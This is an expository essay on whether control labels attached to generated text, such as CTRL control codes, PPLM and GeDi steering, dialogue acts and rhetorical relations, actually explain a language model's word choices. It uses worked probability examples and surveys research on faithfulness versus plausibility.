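# Whether control labels attached to generated text explain a language model's choices

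## Control labels, and what it means to explain a choice

A control label is a tag that names an attribute of a sentence or passage: its style, its topic, its intent, the relation between two people in it. Some text generators take such labels as instructions. Some print them beside the text so that a reader can inspect how it came about. A story generator with two characters, Mara and Tobias, might print this:

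> [rivals] Mara found Tobias's name at the top of the list and tore the page off the board.

The label fits, and most readers would take it as the reason the program had Mara tear down the page. They may be right, but a program could print the same line even if the word "rivals" had no influence on the sentence. We can't tell whether it did without knowing something about how the program produced the sentence.

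### What the model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Gârbacea and Mei (2020), in *Neural Language Generation*, a survey of the field, write the probability of a whole text as a product of these steps:

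p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Conditioning on a label adds the label to the model's input. If c is the label, each factor p(xᵢ | earlier tokens) becomes p(xᵢ | earlier tokens, c), and the rest of the procedure stays the same. The label shifts probabilities but, as Gârbacea and Mei point out, places no hard constraint on the output, so a sentence written under the label "rivals" can still be friendly.

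Bayes' rule shows how much a label should shift a token's probability. The probability of a token given the label is proportional to the token's probability without the label, multiplied by the probability that the finished text will have the attribute if this token comes next. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) starts from this rule to develop a method for steering a model without retraining it.

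For example, suppose the text has reached "Mara found Tobias's name at the top of the list and", and the model without a label gives "smiled" a probability of 0.30 and "tore" 0.05. Suppose also that the finished text shows rivalry 10 percent of the time after "smiled" and 80 percent of the time after "tore". A rivalry label weights each word by the product of its two probabilities, which is 0.03 for "smiled" and 0.04 for "tore". The label therefore turns a six-to-one lead for "smiled" into a four-to-three lead for "tore", but only because the story so far had already given "tore" a fair chance. If "tore" had started at 0.02, its product would have been 0.016 and "smiled" would have remained more likely.

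"Choice" here means only that the model produced one continuation and not others. The word implies no intention. Yin and Neubig (2022) show in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* that it helps to name the alternative, because the same output can have different explanations depending on what it is compared with. They gave the model GPT-2 the words "Can you stop the dog from", and it continued with "barking". Their measurements pointed to the input word "dog" as the reason it produced "barking" rather than "crying", and to "stop" as the reason it produced "barking" rather than "walking".

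So Mara's sentence contains many choices. The label "rivals" could explain why the program wrote "tore" rather than "smiled", but it could hardly explain the choice of "tore" over "ripped", or "board" over "wall". When the program picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, a label can explain those probabilities but not which token was picked.

A model can also make a choice well before it writes the word that reveals it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked a model to complete a rhyming couplet after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended its line with "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the internal features associated with "rabbit", the line ended in "a powerful habit". Those features therefore had a causal effect on the line, although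 no label marked them. A control label presented as a reason has to meet a similar standard, which is that changing the label should change the text.

### Where a label comes from

A supplied label comes from a user or another program before the model generates the text. The model CTRL uses such labels. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026) describes CTRL as learning control codes that are prepended to the input and steer the text towards an attribute.

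A self-written label also precedes the text, but the system that generates the text picks it. Such a system has two parts, a selector that picks the label and a writer that produces text conditioned on it. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) calls the general scheme "plan-then-generate". The system first draws a plan from a probability distribution that depends on the input, then draws the text from a distribution that depends on both the input and the plan. The plan can be structured and readable, or it can be an abstract vector that no reader could interpret. A control label is a very short, readable plan.

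A classifier, a parser or the model itself assigns an after-the-fact label by reading the finished text. For example, *Thought Branches* (2025) studied the reasoning that models write out before they answer. It used a second model, GPT-4.1-mini, to tag each piece of the finished reasoning with its function, such as generating a plan or carrying out an action. The tags may be accurate, but they cannot have influenced the reasoning, because it was already complete.

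One system can combine all of these. In the story generator from *Towards Inter-character Relationship-driven Story Generation* (Vijjini, Brahman and Chaturvedi, 2022), the user supplies a set of relationships, a selector picks one of them (or none) before each sentence, and a sentiment tool labels existing stories.

The printed tag looks the same in every case, and its place on the page is no guide, since a program can just as easily print an after-the-fact label above the sentence as below it. Collecting more output does not necessarily help either. Picture one program that draws a label and then writes a sentence to suit, and another that writes a sentence and then labels it. By the ordinary rules of probability,

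p(label) · p(sentence | label) = p(sentence) · p(label | sentence).

The left side describes the first program and the right side the second. If their probabilities match, both programs produce every pair of label and sentence equally often, so no number of samples could tell them apart. The difference appears only when someone intervenes. Changing "rivals" to "friends" before the first program writes can change what Mara does, but the second program writes the sentence before it produces a label, so changing the label cannot affect the sentence.

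That is why the order matters. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) similarly conjectures that a longer explanation is more likely to reveal how a model decided if the model writes it before its answer rather than afterwards, because the answer is then conditioned on the explanation. This is reasonable, but although a label that comes first can influence the text, the model writing the text can still ignore it.

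### Steering, describing and explaining

People who call a label informative may mean any of three things. The first is that it steers the text, so a different label would have changed the probabilities of what followed. The second is that it describes the text accurately, because the text shows the attribute it names. The third is that it explains the text, because it is part of the reason the model wrote this and not something else.

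A label can change what a model writes without accurately describing the result. If a scene in which Mara and Tobias are about to marry carries the label "rivals", the label might make "teased" more probable than "kissed", and the model might write that Mara teased Tobias about his tie all the way to the altar. The label would have affected the choice of word, but few readers would see two rivals in that sentence. Researchers usually check whether outputs match their labels by measuring control accuracy, the share of outputs in which a judge or a classifier finds the attribute that the label names.

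A label can even be set correctly inside the system and still fail to steer the text usefully. *The Illusion of Control* (Bing and Shao, 2026) tested models that write reviews from a concept code, a list of numbers divided into one part for each attribute. The main test used sentiment, gender, cuisine and tense. Small classifiers read the attributes off the code, so an obvious way to request a certain kind of review is to adjust the code until the classifiers output the wanted labels. This adjustment produced the wanted labels, but an outside evaluator found the requested attributes in the reviews only 41 to 47 percent of the time across four models, where guessing gives about 42.5 percent.

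Bing and Shao traced the failure to the code itself, which lay three to seven times farther from the codes seen in training than a working code did. Anyone who had inspected only the classifiers' readings would have concluded that the label was in effect. When a small network supplied the typical code for a set of labels, the same models reached 55 to 76 percent on a combination of attributes absent from their training data.

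The gap between describing a choice and explaining it is harder to see because the output looks correct. The best evidence comes from a related kind of tag, the citation numbers that question-answering systems attach to their sentences. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The citation is correct, but the model may have known the answer from its training and attached a suitable document afterwards, which they call post-rationalization. The output is the same whether or not the model used the document, so they argue that an evaluator needs to know how the model produced the answer as well as what it cited.

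Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how weakly such tags can be tied to their sentences. A seven-billion-parameter model answered questions from five passages and ended each sentence with one citation. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four consecutive words of the answer into a passage that the model had not cited for that sentence, left the original source in place, and ran the model again. In one case, the model had named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. When they pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

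The citation moved in this way for 9 to 15 percent of the sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3 percent on a set based on web pages. The planted words caused the move, since the model always picked its most probable token and would have reproduced its first answer without them. Wallat and colleagues had reported far higher rates, up to 57 percent, with a larger model but without subtracting a control run. Khan and Bhuyan show that this omission can matter a great deal, because in one version of the test their raw rates of 79 to 90 percent reflected only how they had selected the cases. The lower figures are therefore safer, but they show only that the citation followed surface wording after the planting. We can naturally infer, but have not shown, that the original, correct citation came about in the same way.

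A label can also influence the writer's text in general and correctly describe a particular sentence, yet not explain why the writer produced that sentence. If Tobias has spent ten pages sabotaging Mara's work, the writer may produce the torn page whether the label is "rivals", "colleagues" or absent.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", from faithfulness, "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) keeps this distinction and adds utility, meaning whether an explanation helps people do what they set out to do.

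"Faithful" has a second use that causes confusion with control labels in particular. Vijjini and colleagues use "relationship faithfulness" to mean that a story shows the relationships the user asked for, which is control accuracy. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes the same confusion more widely, with some researchers calling an output faithful when it reflects the user's input and others when the stated reasoning reflects the model's internal process. A system can reflect the user's input very well even if its labels explain little about its choices.

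A convincing label can be unfaithful mostly because readers can't see the model's computation. The reader of Mara's sentence can compare "rivals" with the torn page, and they match. That comparison tests whether the label describes the sentence, but not whether it explains why the model wrote it. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Training can widen the gap between how convincing a label is and how faithful it is. If developers train a component on human-written explanations, it learns to produce what people find fitting, and nothing in that training ties its output to the model's own process.

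Labels that a model assigns to its own finished text have the same weakness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model generates an explanation of its answer by the same process it used to generate the answer, without access to information about how that process ran. The paper also cites studies in which people found such explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong.

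An explanation can be useful without showing why a system gave its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the highlights that look sensible and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words did not affect any answer.

A plausible explanation can still be true. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), every model tested produced explanations of its own answers that helped other models predict its behaviour, and for the best of them the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This is evidence that the explanations carry information about how the models decide, but it is weaker evidence about what causes their choices, since a label can help prediction merely by correlating with the cause. For example, someone told that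 Mara and Tobias are "rivals" will better predict what Mara does next, even if a classifier added the label after the text was written.

A label the model writes itself has a better claim to explain its choices than one added later, because the model at least receives it as input. Jacovi and Goldberg would still ask for a test. They hold that anyone who calls a method "inherently interpretable" has to prove it. Their example is attention, the weights by which a model draws on different parts of its input. Researchers first took these weights for built-in explanations, but later work cast doubt on them. Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against judging an explanation as simply faithful or unfaithful. Any explanation simplifies what it explains, so it will fail somewhere, and it is more useful to measure how faithful it is, for which model and on which inputs. A one-word label for a whole sentence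 is bound to leave out much of the computation. "Rivals" might explain fairly well why Mara tore the page and did not smile, without explaining at all why there was a list.

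## How labels steer text and how they are read off finished text

A label can influence a sentence only if some step in producing the sentence uses it. Some systems put the label in the model's input. Others use it to change the model's internal calculations or final probabilities, or to choose between candidate words. If we know which step uses the label, we know what to change to test whether it made a difference.

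### Labels in the input

Developers can train a model on text that already carries labels. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) did this in *CTRL*, training a model of 1.63 billion parameters, which was large at the time, on 140 gigabytes of text. They took their labels, called control codes, from information that came with the text. Wikipedia articles got the code "Wikipedia", product reviews got "Reviews", and posts from a Reddit forum about low-carbohydrate eating got "Diet". They cut the text into short sequences and put the code in front of each one.

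Training then adjusted the model's parameters, as for any language model, to make the token that actually follows more probable. Since the code stands at the front of every sequence, the model learns p(text | label), the probability of a text given its label. The model learns whatever patterns distinguish the texts under "Diet" from the others, since the training data contain no definition of that code.

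CTRL converts the control code into a vector, a list of numbers, as it does any other token. The calculation for each later word can draw on that vector and on the vectors of all the words so far. The control code can therefore affect every word, but so can the rest of the input.

The codes could greatly change what CTRL wrote. Given the opening "A knife", it produced a scene with screaming and a spider under the code "Horror", but under "Reviews" it wrote that a knife "is a tool and this one does the job well". Some training texts had carried their web address as a code, so Keskar and colleagues could also use made-up addresses as codes. One was for a CNN report on a meeting between the US president and the British prime minister. When the address contained the year 2007, the president in the story was George W. Bush. With 2014 it was Barack Obama, and with 2018 Donald Trump.

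In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) used the same arrangement to train general-purpose models more efficiently. They put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of the document for the first 90 percent of training, then left the domains out for the last 10 percent so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average test score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion.

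The addresses also steered the finished model. It answered 60.9 percent of a set of common-sense questions correctly when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, 54.7 percent with no address, and 53.6 percent with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

Gao and colleagues then replaced every address with a random string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0", and trained another model. Its average score was 56.7, the same as with readable addresses. They ran each experiment only once, so small differences between kinds of label may be noise, but the result suggests that the labels improved training by marking which documents belonged together. A random string can do that as well as a meaningful name, even though it would not explain anything to a reader.

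Training with labels can also make a model worse at inferring the hidden properties of a text from a short piece of it. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found this by comparing models trained with and without metadata on artificial text generated from formal grammars. Presumably a model that can usually read these properties off a label gets less practice at working them out from the words.

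### Labels applied from outside the model

Training a large model on a new set of labels is expensive. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, left the model as it was and added a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to have a certain attribute. By Bayes' rule, the two together are enough for steering:

p(text | label) ∝ p(text) · p(label | text)

The language model supplies p(text) and the classifier supplies p(label | text). The classifier can be very small. Dathathri and colleagues used word lists for topics and a single layer with about a thousand parameters per attribute for sentiment. Their language model, a version of GPT-2, had 345 million parameters.

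Their method, PPLM, works on the model's memory of the text so far. While a model like GPT-2 generates, it stores intermediate results for every earlier word and uses them to compute the next one. Before each new word, PPLM does the following:

1. The classifier computes the probability of the wanted label from the model's current state.
2. The program calculates which small change to the stored results would raise that probability, and makes the change. It usually repeats this three to ten times.
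3. The model computes new next-word probabilities from the altered results, and the program picks a word.

Dathathri and colleagues describe the changes as "gradual reinterpretations of the past". If the changes are too large, the text turns into nonsense that still gets a high score from the classifier. PPLM therefore also pulls the probabilities back towards those of the unaltered model. A user can set the steering strength, and zero gives the original model.

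With PPLM, the label never appears in the model's input. When PPLM steered GPT-2 towards negative sentiment, GPT-2 continued "The potato" with "is a pretty bad idea", although the word "negative" was not in the prompt. To test the label's influence, someone would have to change or switch off the classifier, because the prompt contains no label to edit.

*GeDi* (2020) intervenes later, after the model has computed its next-word probabilities. A second language model, trained with control codes like CTRL, scores each candidate word. It computes how probable the text so far, including the candidate, would be under the label and how probable it would be under the opposite label, such as "rivals" and "not rivals". If the text is four times as probable under "rivals", and both labels were equally likely to begin with, the probability of "rivals" is 0.8. Lin and Riedl (2021), in *Plug-and-Blend*,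 who built on this method, give the rule for combining the two models. In slightly simplified notation, it is

P(word | text, label) ∝ P_LM(word | text) · P(label | text + word)^ω

P_LM is the probability from the original model, and the exponent ω sets the strength of control.

In the earlier example from Mara's story, ω was 1, and the label "rivals" gave "tore" a four-to-three lead over "smiled". Setting ω to 2 squares the label's factors of 0.80 and 0.10, which makes "tore" more than ten times as likely as "smiled". A reader would see the same label in both cases, though it has far more influence in the second.

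Researchers now also use labels of this kind for safety, with the language model acting as its own classifier. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harmfulness and inserted a marker for potentially unsafe content into the harmful passages, at random positions amounting to 5 percent of their length. During training the model learns to predict the marker like any other token, so the probability it gives the marker measures how harmful the text looks.

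During generation, the program extends several candidate texts one word at a time. After each word, it checks how likely the marker is to come next in each text and discards the half where the marker is most likely. From the rest, it keeps the texts to which the model assigns the highest probability. The marker can therefore steer the output without appearing in it. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) uses the same kind of marker and notes that it requires no change to how training measures error.

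The full set of measures in *Safety Pretraining* cut the rate at which models complied with harmful requests from 38.8 to 8.4 percent. Maini and colleagues measured this after further training on mathematics problems, which tends to weaken safety training. Changes to the training text alone, without the marker, cut the rate to 20.0 percent, so the marker and the search probably account for much of the remaining improvement.

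A classifier places the markers, so a model trained on them would learn to recognise what the classifier flags, including some of its mistakes. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used the safety classifier from the same project to score a much larger collection of text. An audit of 975 documents that the classifier had rated "severe", the highest level of harm, confirmed only 2.7 percent as severe and found 61 percent to be benign. Typical mistakes included safety data sheets, source code and web domain ownership records.

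### Discourse relations from a parser

Labels can also name the relation between one clause and the next, such as cause, condition or contrast. Linguists call these rhetorical relations, and programs called discourse parsers identify them in finished text. In *Language Model Sentence Completion with a Parser-Driven Rhetorical Control Method*, Zingale and Kalita (2024) used such a parser while the language model was still generating the text.

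They gave the system the beginning of a sentence, such as "He came to my house,", and a relation that the next clause should have to it. The language model, BLOOM, proposes a shortlist of next words, made up of the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to 75 percent, with a maximum of 100 words. The program attaches each word in turn to the text so far, and the parser scores how well the result fits the relation. It then picks the word with the highest value of

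P(word | text)^0.3 · (parser's score)^0.7

and repeats the process until the parser detects that the clause is complete.

The label affects only the choice within the shortlist. It does not change the model's input or its stored results, and a word outside the shortlist cannot be chosen, however well it fits the relation. The choice is not random, because the program always takes the word with the highest value, so the label changes the output whenever it changes which word ranks first.

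Zingale and Kalita also measured where in the clause the parser had the most influence. For each word, they took the difference between the highest and lowest parser scores on the shortlist. A small difference means the parser cannot change the ranking much. Across 560 completions, the average difference was 0.42 for the first word, 0.18 for the second, and below 0.1 after the fourth. The first word often determines the relation, since a contrast in English typically begins with "but" or "instead". After "but", the language model continues with a contrast with little further steering from the parser.

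So the label influences most of the clause indirectly, by leading the model to write "but", which then shapes what follows. Changing the label after the first word would probably change little, though that would not mean the label had no effect on the rest of the clause.

The parser assigned the requested relation to 80 percent of the completions, though this was the same parser that had steered them. The rate was 95 percent when the requested relation was contrast but only 34 percent when it was evaluation, where the new clause is meant to assess what came before.

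Yokogawa, Ishigaki and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Plug-and-Play Models for Rhetorical Structure Control in Text Generation*, steered relations with PPLM instead, replacing its topic classifier with a classifier of rhetorical relations. A clause can have one relation to its neighbour and another to a larger block of text. Their system generates a candidate word for each relation and keeps the one the classifier scores as the better fit for the whole requested structure.

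Steering raised the score for correct relations from 56.7 to 60.5 out of 100, so the unsteered model did nearly as well without any relation labels. This is likely because both versions received the key phrases of the text and their positions, which already fixed much of its structure. Many sentences in the steered texts would probably have had the right relation without their labels.

### One label for each sentence

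Longer texts need a series of labels. In *Sequentially Controlled Text Generation*, Spangher, Hua and colleagues (2023) generated news articles from a headline and a label for each sentence. Each label names its sentence's function in the story, such as "Main Event", "Previous Event", "Evaluation" or "Expectation". In one generated article, about a food retailer planning to sell shares abroad, a sentence labelled "Previous Event" is about a company that hopes to lead the market in convenience groceries. Most readers would probably call that an expectation.

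The system multiplies the language model's word probabilities by a classifier's estimate of how well the text fits the labels. Spangher and colleagues compared three settings that differ in which labels the classifier takes into account. For a word in sentence k of an article with S sentences, the factors are:

| Setting | Factor applied to each candidate word |
|---|---|
| Current label only | p(cₖ given the text with this word) |
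| Past labels | p(c₁, …, cₖ given the text with this word) |
| Full sequence | p(c₁, …, c_S given the text with this word) |

Here c₁ is the label of the first sentence, c₂ is the label of the second, and so on. In practice, the system used only labels up to three sentences away.

In the full-sequence setting, the label of a later sentence can affect the wording of an earlier one. Suppose the next three sentences of Mara and Tobias's story are labeled "rivals", "rivals" and "friends". The "friends" label might make the second sentence milder. A reader who sees only "rivals" beside that sentence would miss part of the reason for its wording, and swapping that label alone would not reveal it.

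Two annotators with experience in journalism judged whether the sentences matched their labels. With the best method of applying the labels, 44.4 percent of sentences matched when the system used only the current label, 64.4 percent when it also used past labels, and 66.7 percent when it used the full sequence of labels. Without any labels, 20.0 percent matched by coincidence. In articles written by journalists, 93.3 percent matched. The test used only ten articles for each version of the system, so the difference between 64.4 and 66.7 percent is too small to mean much.

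Spangher and colleagues also trained a model to take the labels as part of its input, as CTRL does. When it received only the current label, 22.2 percent of its sentences matched the label, hardly more than with no label.

The system could also edit each sentence after writing it. The editor replaced the words that most affected the classifier's output with words that better suited the label. With this step, 88.9 percent of sentences matched their labels in the version that used past labels. But when the model wrote without any labels and the editor then revised the sentences, 64.4 percent matched, the same share as when the model wrote under the current label before editing. We therefore can't tell from the number of matching sentences whether a label guided the writing or only the revision.

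A label's strength can also vary from one sentence to the next. In Lin and Riedl's system, a user chooses topics for a story and the range of sentences each topic should cover. A planner makes each topic strongest in the middle of its range and weaker towards both ends, and the system mixes topics where their ranges overlap. In one test, the preceding sentence was about people protesting against a court ruling. The system followed it with a sentence about a coach in a wheelchair when sports was at full strength, and with one about a bank that had failed to pay its creditors when business was at full strength.

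The results for intermediate mixes were less orderly. A separate classifier gave a sports score of 84 percent to the sentence written with an even mix, but only 65 percent to the one written with three quarters sports. Over many such series, stronger control brought the sentences closer to the intended order but also made them less probable under the original language model, which may mean they were less fluent.

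### How much a label changes a word

All of these methods change probabilities, so the effect of a label on a word can be expressed as a number. For example, suppose a text has reached "Mara wanted the job," and the model gives "but" a probability of 0.10 as the next word without a label. Under the label "contrast" it gives "but" 0.40. These figures are invented. The usual measure of the change is the logarithm of the ratio, here to base 2:

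log₂(0.40 / 0.10) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits

Each bit is a doubling of the word's probability. Zero means the label made no difference, and a negative result means the label made the word less likely.

The 2 bits describe one word at one point in one text. We can add up the gains of all the words in a sentence to get the gain for the whole sentence, because the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words. If "but" gains 2 bits and the other words gain nothing, the sentence gains 2 bits. The parser experiment suggests that gains can be concentrated at the start. Once "but" is in place, the later words may gain nothing from the label, even if they are there because of the label.

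The result also depends on the comparison. If "but" has a probability of 0.05 under the label "elaboration", 0.1 with no label, and 0.4 under "contrast", then "contrast" raises its log probability by 3 bits relative to "elaboration" and by 2 bits relative to no label. Both figures are correct, so anyone who reports such a gain has to state the baseline.

Some systems have no natural baseline without a label. PPLM has one, because its strength can be set to zero. CTRL was always trained with a code at the start of its input, so input without one would be unfamiliar, and any change in its probabilities might come from that unfamiliarity. When Gao and colleagues trained a model only on documents with addresses and tested it without them, its average score was 50.3, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model. Leaving the addresses out of the last part of training solved the problem, and it also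 makes the model without an address a fair baseline for measuring what an address does. For a model like CTRL, comparing one label with another is safer.

### Reading a label off finished text

A model that has learned p(text | label) can also work in the opposite direction. It computes how probable a finished text is under each label in turn, and Bayes' rule converts the results into probabilities for the labels:

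p(label | text) ∝ p(text | label) · p(label)

The last factor, the prior, is how probable each label was before anyone looked at the text. Suppose a short passage has a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁹ under "rivals" and 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ under "friends". If both labels were equally likely beforehand, the priors cancel out, and the probability of "rivals" given the passage is 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. If only one story in ten was about rivals and the rest were about friends, that probability would fall to about 0.31.

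Keskar and colleagues used this calculation, which they called source attribution, to identify which parts of CTRL's training data a sentence most resembled. They gave all sources equal priors, because priors based on the real amounts of data favoured the largest sources too heavily. For a sentence about a landlord suing over unpaid rent, the top source was a forum for legal advice. But the method was sensitive to small details. The top two sources for "Global warming is a lie." were forums for unpopular opinions and conspiracy theories, but without the full stop they were a forum for simple explanations and one for science.

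Keskar and colleagues warn that the method only describes correlations in text and does not measure truth. It does not measure causes either, because the calculation uses only the finished words and the model's probabilities, not how the words came to be written. It also divides all the probability among the listed labels, even if none of them fits. In the invented example, "rivals" would still get 0.8 if the passage were a million times less probable under both labels, because only the ratio between the two probabilities matters.

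Keskar and colleagues tested CTRL on the opening of Shakespeare's first sonnet, among other texts. It ranked Project Gutenberg, a collection of old books, as the top source. That is a sensible indication of where such language occurs, but no control code steered the writing of those lines, since Shakespeare wrote them centuries before control codes existed.

The four-to-one ratio between "rivals" and "friends" does measure an effect of the label if the same model wrote the passage with the label in its input. The model was then four times as likely to write this passage under "rivals" as under "friends", which is the 2-bit gain from the previous example, added up over a whole passage instead of one word. If the model wrote the passage without a label, the calculation still gives 0.8, although no label affected the writing.

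When a different model wrote the text, the probabilities show only how likely the scoring model would have been to produce the passage under each label, which may be very different from how the other model arrived at it. GeDi also uses one model to score another model's words, but it does so before the program picks each word, and the score helps determine the choice.

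## The case for reading a label as the reason for a sentence

Several research groups have built systems that pick a label and then write a sentence to match it. The groups present the label as explaining why the system wrote that sentence.

### Systems that pick a label and then write

*Towards Explainable and Controllable Open Domain Dialogue Generation with Dialogue Acts* (Xu, Wu and Wu, 2018) describes a chatbot for casual conversation. The chatbot's labels are dialogue acts, which name what a reply does. Six of the acts are statements, questions and answers that either keep to the current topic or switch to a new one. A seventh covers greetings, thanks and requests.

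Three people labelled the dialogue acts in 500 conversations from a Chinese forum, with moderate agreement. A classifier trained on their labels reached 70.1 percent accuracy and then tagged 9 million more conversations, which were used to train two networks. The policy network takes the conversation so far, including its acts, and selects the most probable next act. The generation network takes the last two utterances, with that act attached as a special word, and generates the reply.

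Xu and colleagues then had copies of the chatbot talk to each other. They trained the policy network further, rewarding acts that led to long and relevant conversations, and left the generation network unchanged. Human judges gave their top mark to 24.4 percent of replies before this step and 27.3 percent after it, compared with 18.0 percent for the best of four other chatbots. Conversations with people lasted an average of 5.58 turns, compared with 4.54 for a rival that was also trained for long conversations but used no acts.

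Those results concern the chatbot's quality, while the paper relies on examples to show its interpretability. In one example, someone turns down a lunch because they are on vacation, and the chatbot asks "What are you going to do for your vacation?" The act attached to this reply is the one for a question that switches topic. Xu and colleagues write that the acts "let us know why we have such responses", and they explain this reply as an attempt to change the topic to keep the conversation going. They did not test this explanation.

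RELIST, a story generator by Vijjini and colleagues, works similarly. Each label describes the relationship between two named characters as positive, neutral or negative. Before each new sentence, a selector picks one of the user's relationships or none. One copy of GPT-2 writes the sentence if the selector picked a relationship, and another writes it if not.

RELIST first learned from film plots labelled by a sentiment tool. Its training then alternated between two steps. In the first, the system applied Bayes' rule to each sentence of an existing story, with the selector's probabilities as the prior, and sampled a label from the resulting distribution. In the second, the selector learned to predict the sampled labels and the writer learned to produce the sentences from them. So the labels came after the sentences during training, and came before them only when RELIST wrote its own stories.

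Vijjini and colleagues ran the sentiment tool on the finished stories and found that 42.9 percent of the relationships in them exactly matched a requested one, compared with 33.3 percent for an ordinary GPT-2 trained on the same plots. Human judges preferred RELIST's portrayal of the relationships in 50 percent of comparisons and GPT-2's in 30 percent. To support the claim of interpretability, the paper lists common words under each label, such as "love" and "childhood friend" for positive sentences and "kill" and "death" for negative ones. These lists show that labels and sentences match, but the earlier part of the story might have led to the same words without a label.

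*RSTGen* (Adewoyin, Dutta and He, 2022) arranges its labels in a tree. The tree follows Rhetorical Structure Theory, which divides a text into two parts, names the relation between them, and divides each part again until only short units such as clauses are left. The model takes such a tree, along with key phrases and their places in it, and writes a text to fit. A parser supplied the trees for its training data, about 965,000 Reddit texts. The user can provide a whole tree or let another network predict one.

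To test the control, Adewoyin and colleagues parsed the generated texts and checked whether each relation appeared in the right place. Contrast and condition often did, cause and comparison less often, and mismatches increased with text length. On counter-arguments, RSTGen's best score on an automatic measure of structure and coherence was −0.75, where higher is better. CTRL, a model about ten times larger, scored −0.76. With predicted trees, RSTGen scored −0.86. The paper attributes the system's interpretability to the well-defined theory behind the tree, but it reports no test with readers.

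### Newer versions of the claim

Some dialogue systems learn their own abstract actions, which are lists of numbers without names. Wu, Gung and colleagues (2023), in *DiactTOD*, object that this makes it hard to understand why such a system gives a certain reply. Their system also uses lists of numbers, but it has a table in which each list stands for a dialogue act, or a combination of acts, that people can read. When the system predicts a list that is not in the table, it substitutes the nearest one that is, so every reply starts from a named act or combination of acts.

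More recent systems often get their labels from a general-purpose language model. In *SWI*, Yin, Hwang and Carenini (2025) told an 8-billion-parameter model to state its intent before every sentence and required each statement to "explain the sentence followed up". The model's average score rose from 51.7 to 55.1 percent on mathematics problems and from 51.6 to 61.7 percent on multiple-choice questions. Yin and colleagues also asked people to rate the stated intents, and report that the ratings confirm the intents are coherent, effective and interpretable.

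Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) put "interpretable" in the title of *PsyProbe*, their paper on a counselling system. Before each reply, the system picks two codes from a list of eight that includes "Open Question", "Affirm" and "Advise", and turns them into a plan for the reply. In sessions with 27 participants, 81.5 percent of its utterances were questions, compared with 83.0 percent for human counsellors and 26.3 percent for a plain GPT model. Participants rated qualities such as naturalness, empathy and safety, and a counsellor rated how well the system understood the client's problem. None of these measures tests whether the codes explain the replies.

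### Four premises

These papers leave their argument largely unstated. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. The system fixed the label before it wrote the sentence.
2. With the context held fixed, the sentence depends on the label.
3. The label has the effect that its name describes.
4. That effect answers the question the reader is asking.

If all four are true, it is reasonable to call the label a reason for the sentence.

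The order is easiest to establish, because anyone with access to the program can check it. In the chatbot by Xu and colleagues, the generation network cannot start until it has an act. *Following the TRACE* (2025) describes a system that chooses one of three strategies before it writes an empathetic reply. In *EmoTrace* (2026), one module analyses the client's emotions and plans the reply, and a second puts the plan into words without further analysis.

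Even so, a label that came before the first draft may not explain the final text. After PsyProbe has drafted a reply, another module can add, replace or remove a question. If it removes the question from a reply labelled "Open Question", the label no longer explains the reply the client gets. Putting the label first is also weaker evidence that it explains the reply when the same model writes both in a single output, since the reply might already be determined when the model writes the label. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026) includes a prompt that has the model do this.

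The strongest evidence for the second premise comes from Xu and colleagues. They took the conversations in their test set and had the chatbot reply to them under each act in turn. This table gives the average length of the replies and the share of their words that had not yet appeared in the conversation:

| Type of reply | Length, same topic | Length, new topic | New words, same topic | New words, new topic |
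|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | 5.57 words | 8.21 words | 9.1% | 16.8% |
| Question | 5.21 words | 5.85 words | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Answer | 5.58 words | 8.42 words | 9.4% | 16.6% |

The conversations were the same throughout, so the acts must have caused the differences. Further training of the policy network provides more evidence. It left the generation network unchanged, so the chatbot could reply differently to the same conversation only by picking a different act. After this training, the judges marked 34.1 percent of replies as irrelevant or senseless, up from 27.9 percent, though they also gave top marks to a larger share.

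These results are averages, so a particular reply might have been the same under another act because the preceding conversation was enough to produce it. In PsyProbe, the labels may matter less. When Park and colleagues removed the component that picks the codes and plans the reply, the replies' similarity to those of human counsellors fell only from 0.5540 to 0.5525. They suggest that some of their measures are not sensitive enough to detect changes in wording. The codes may also have added little to what the rest of the system supplied.

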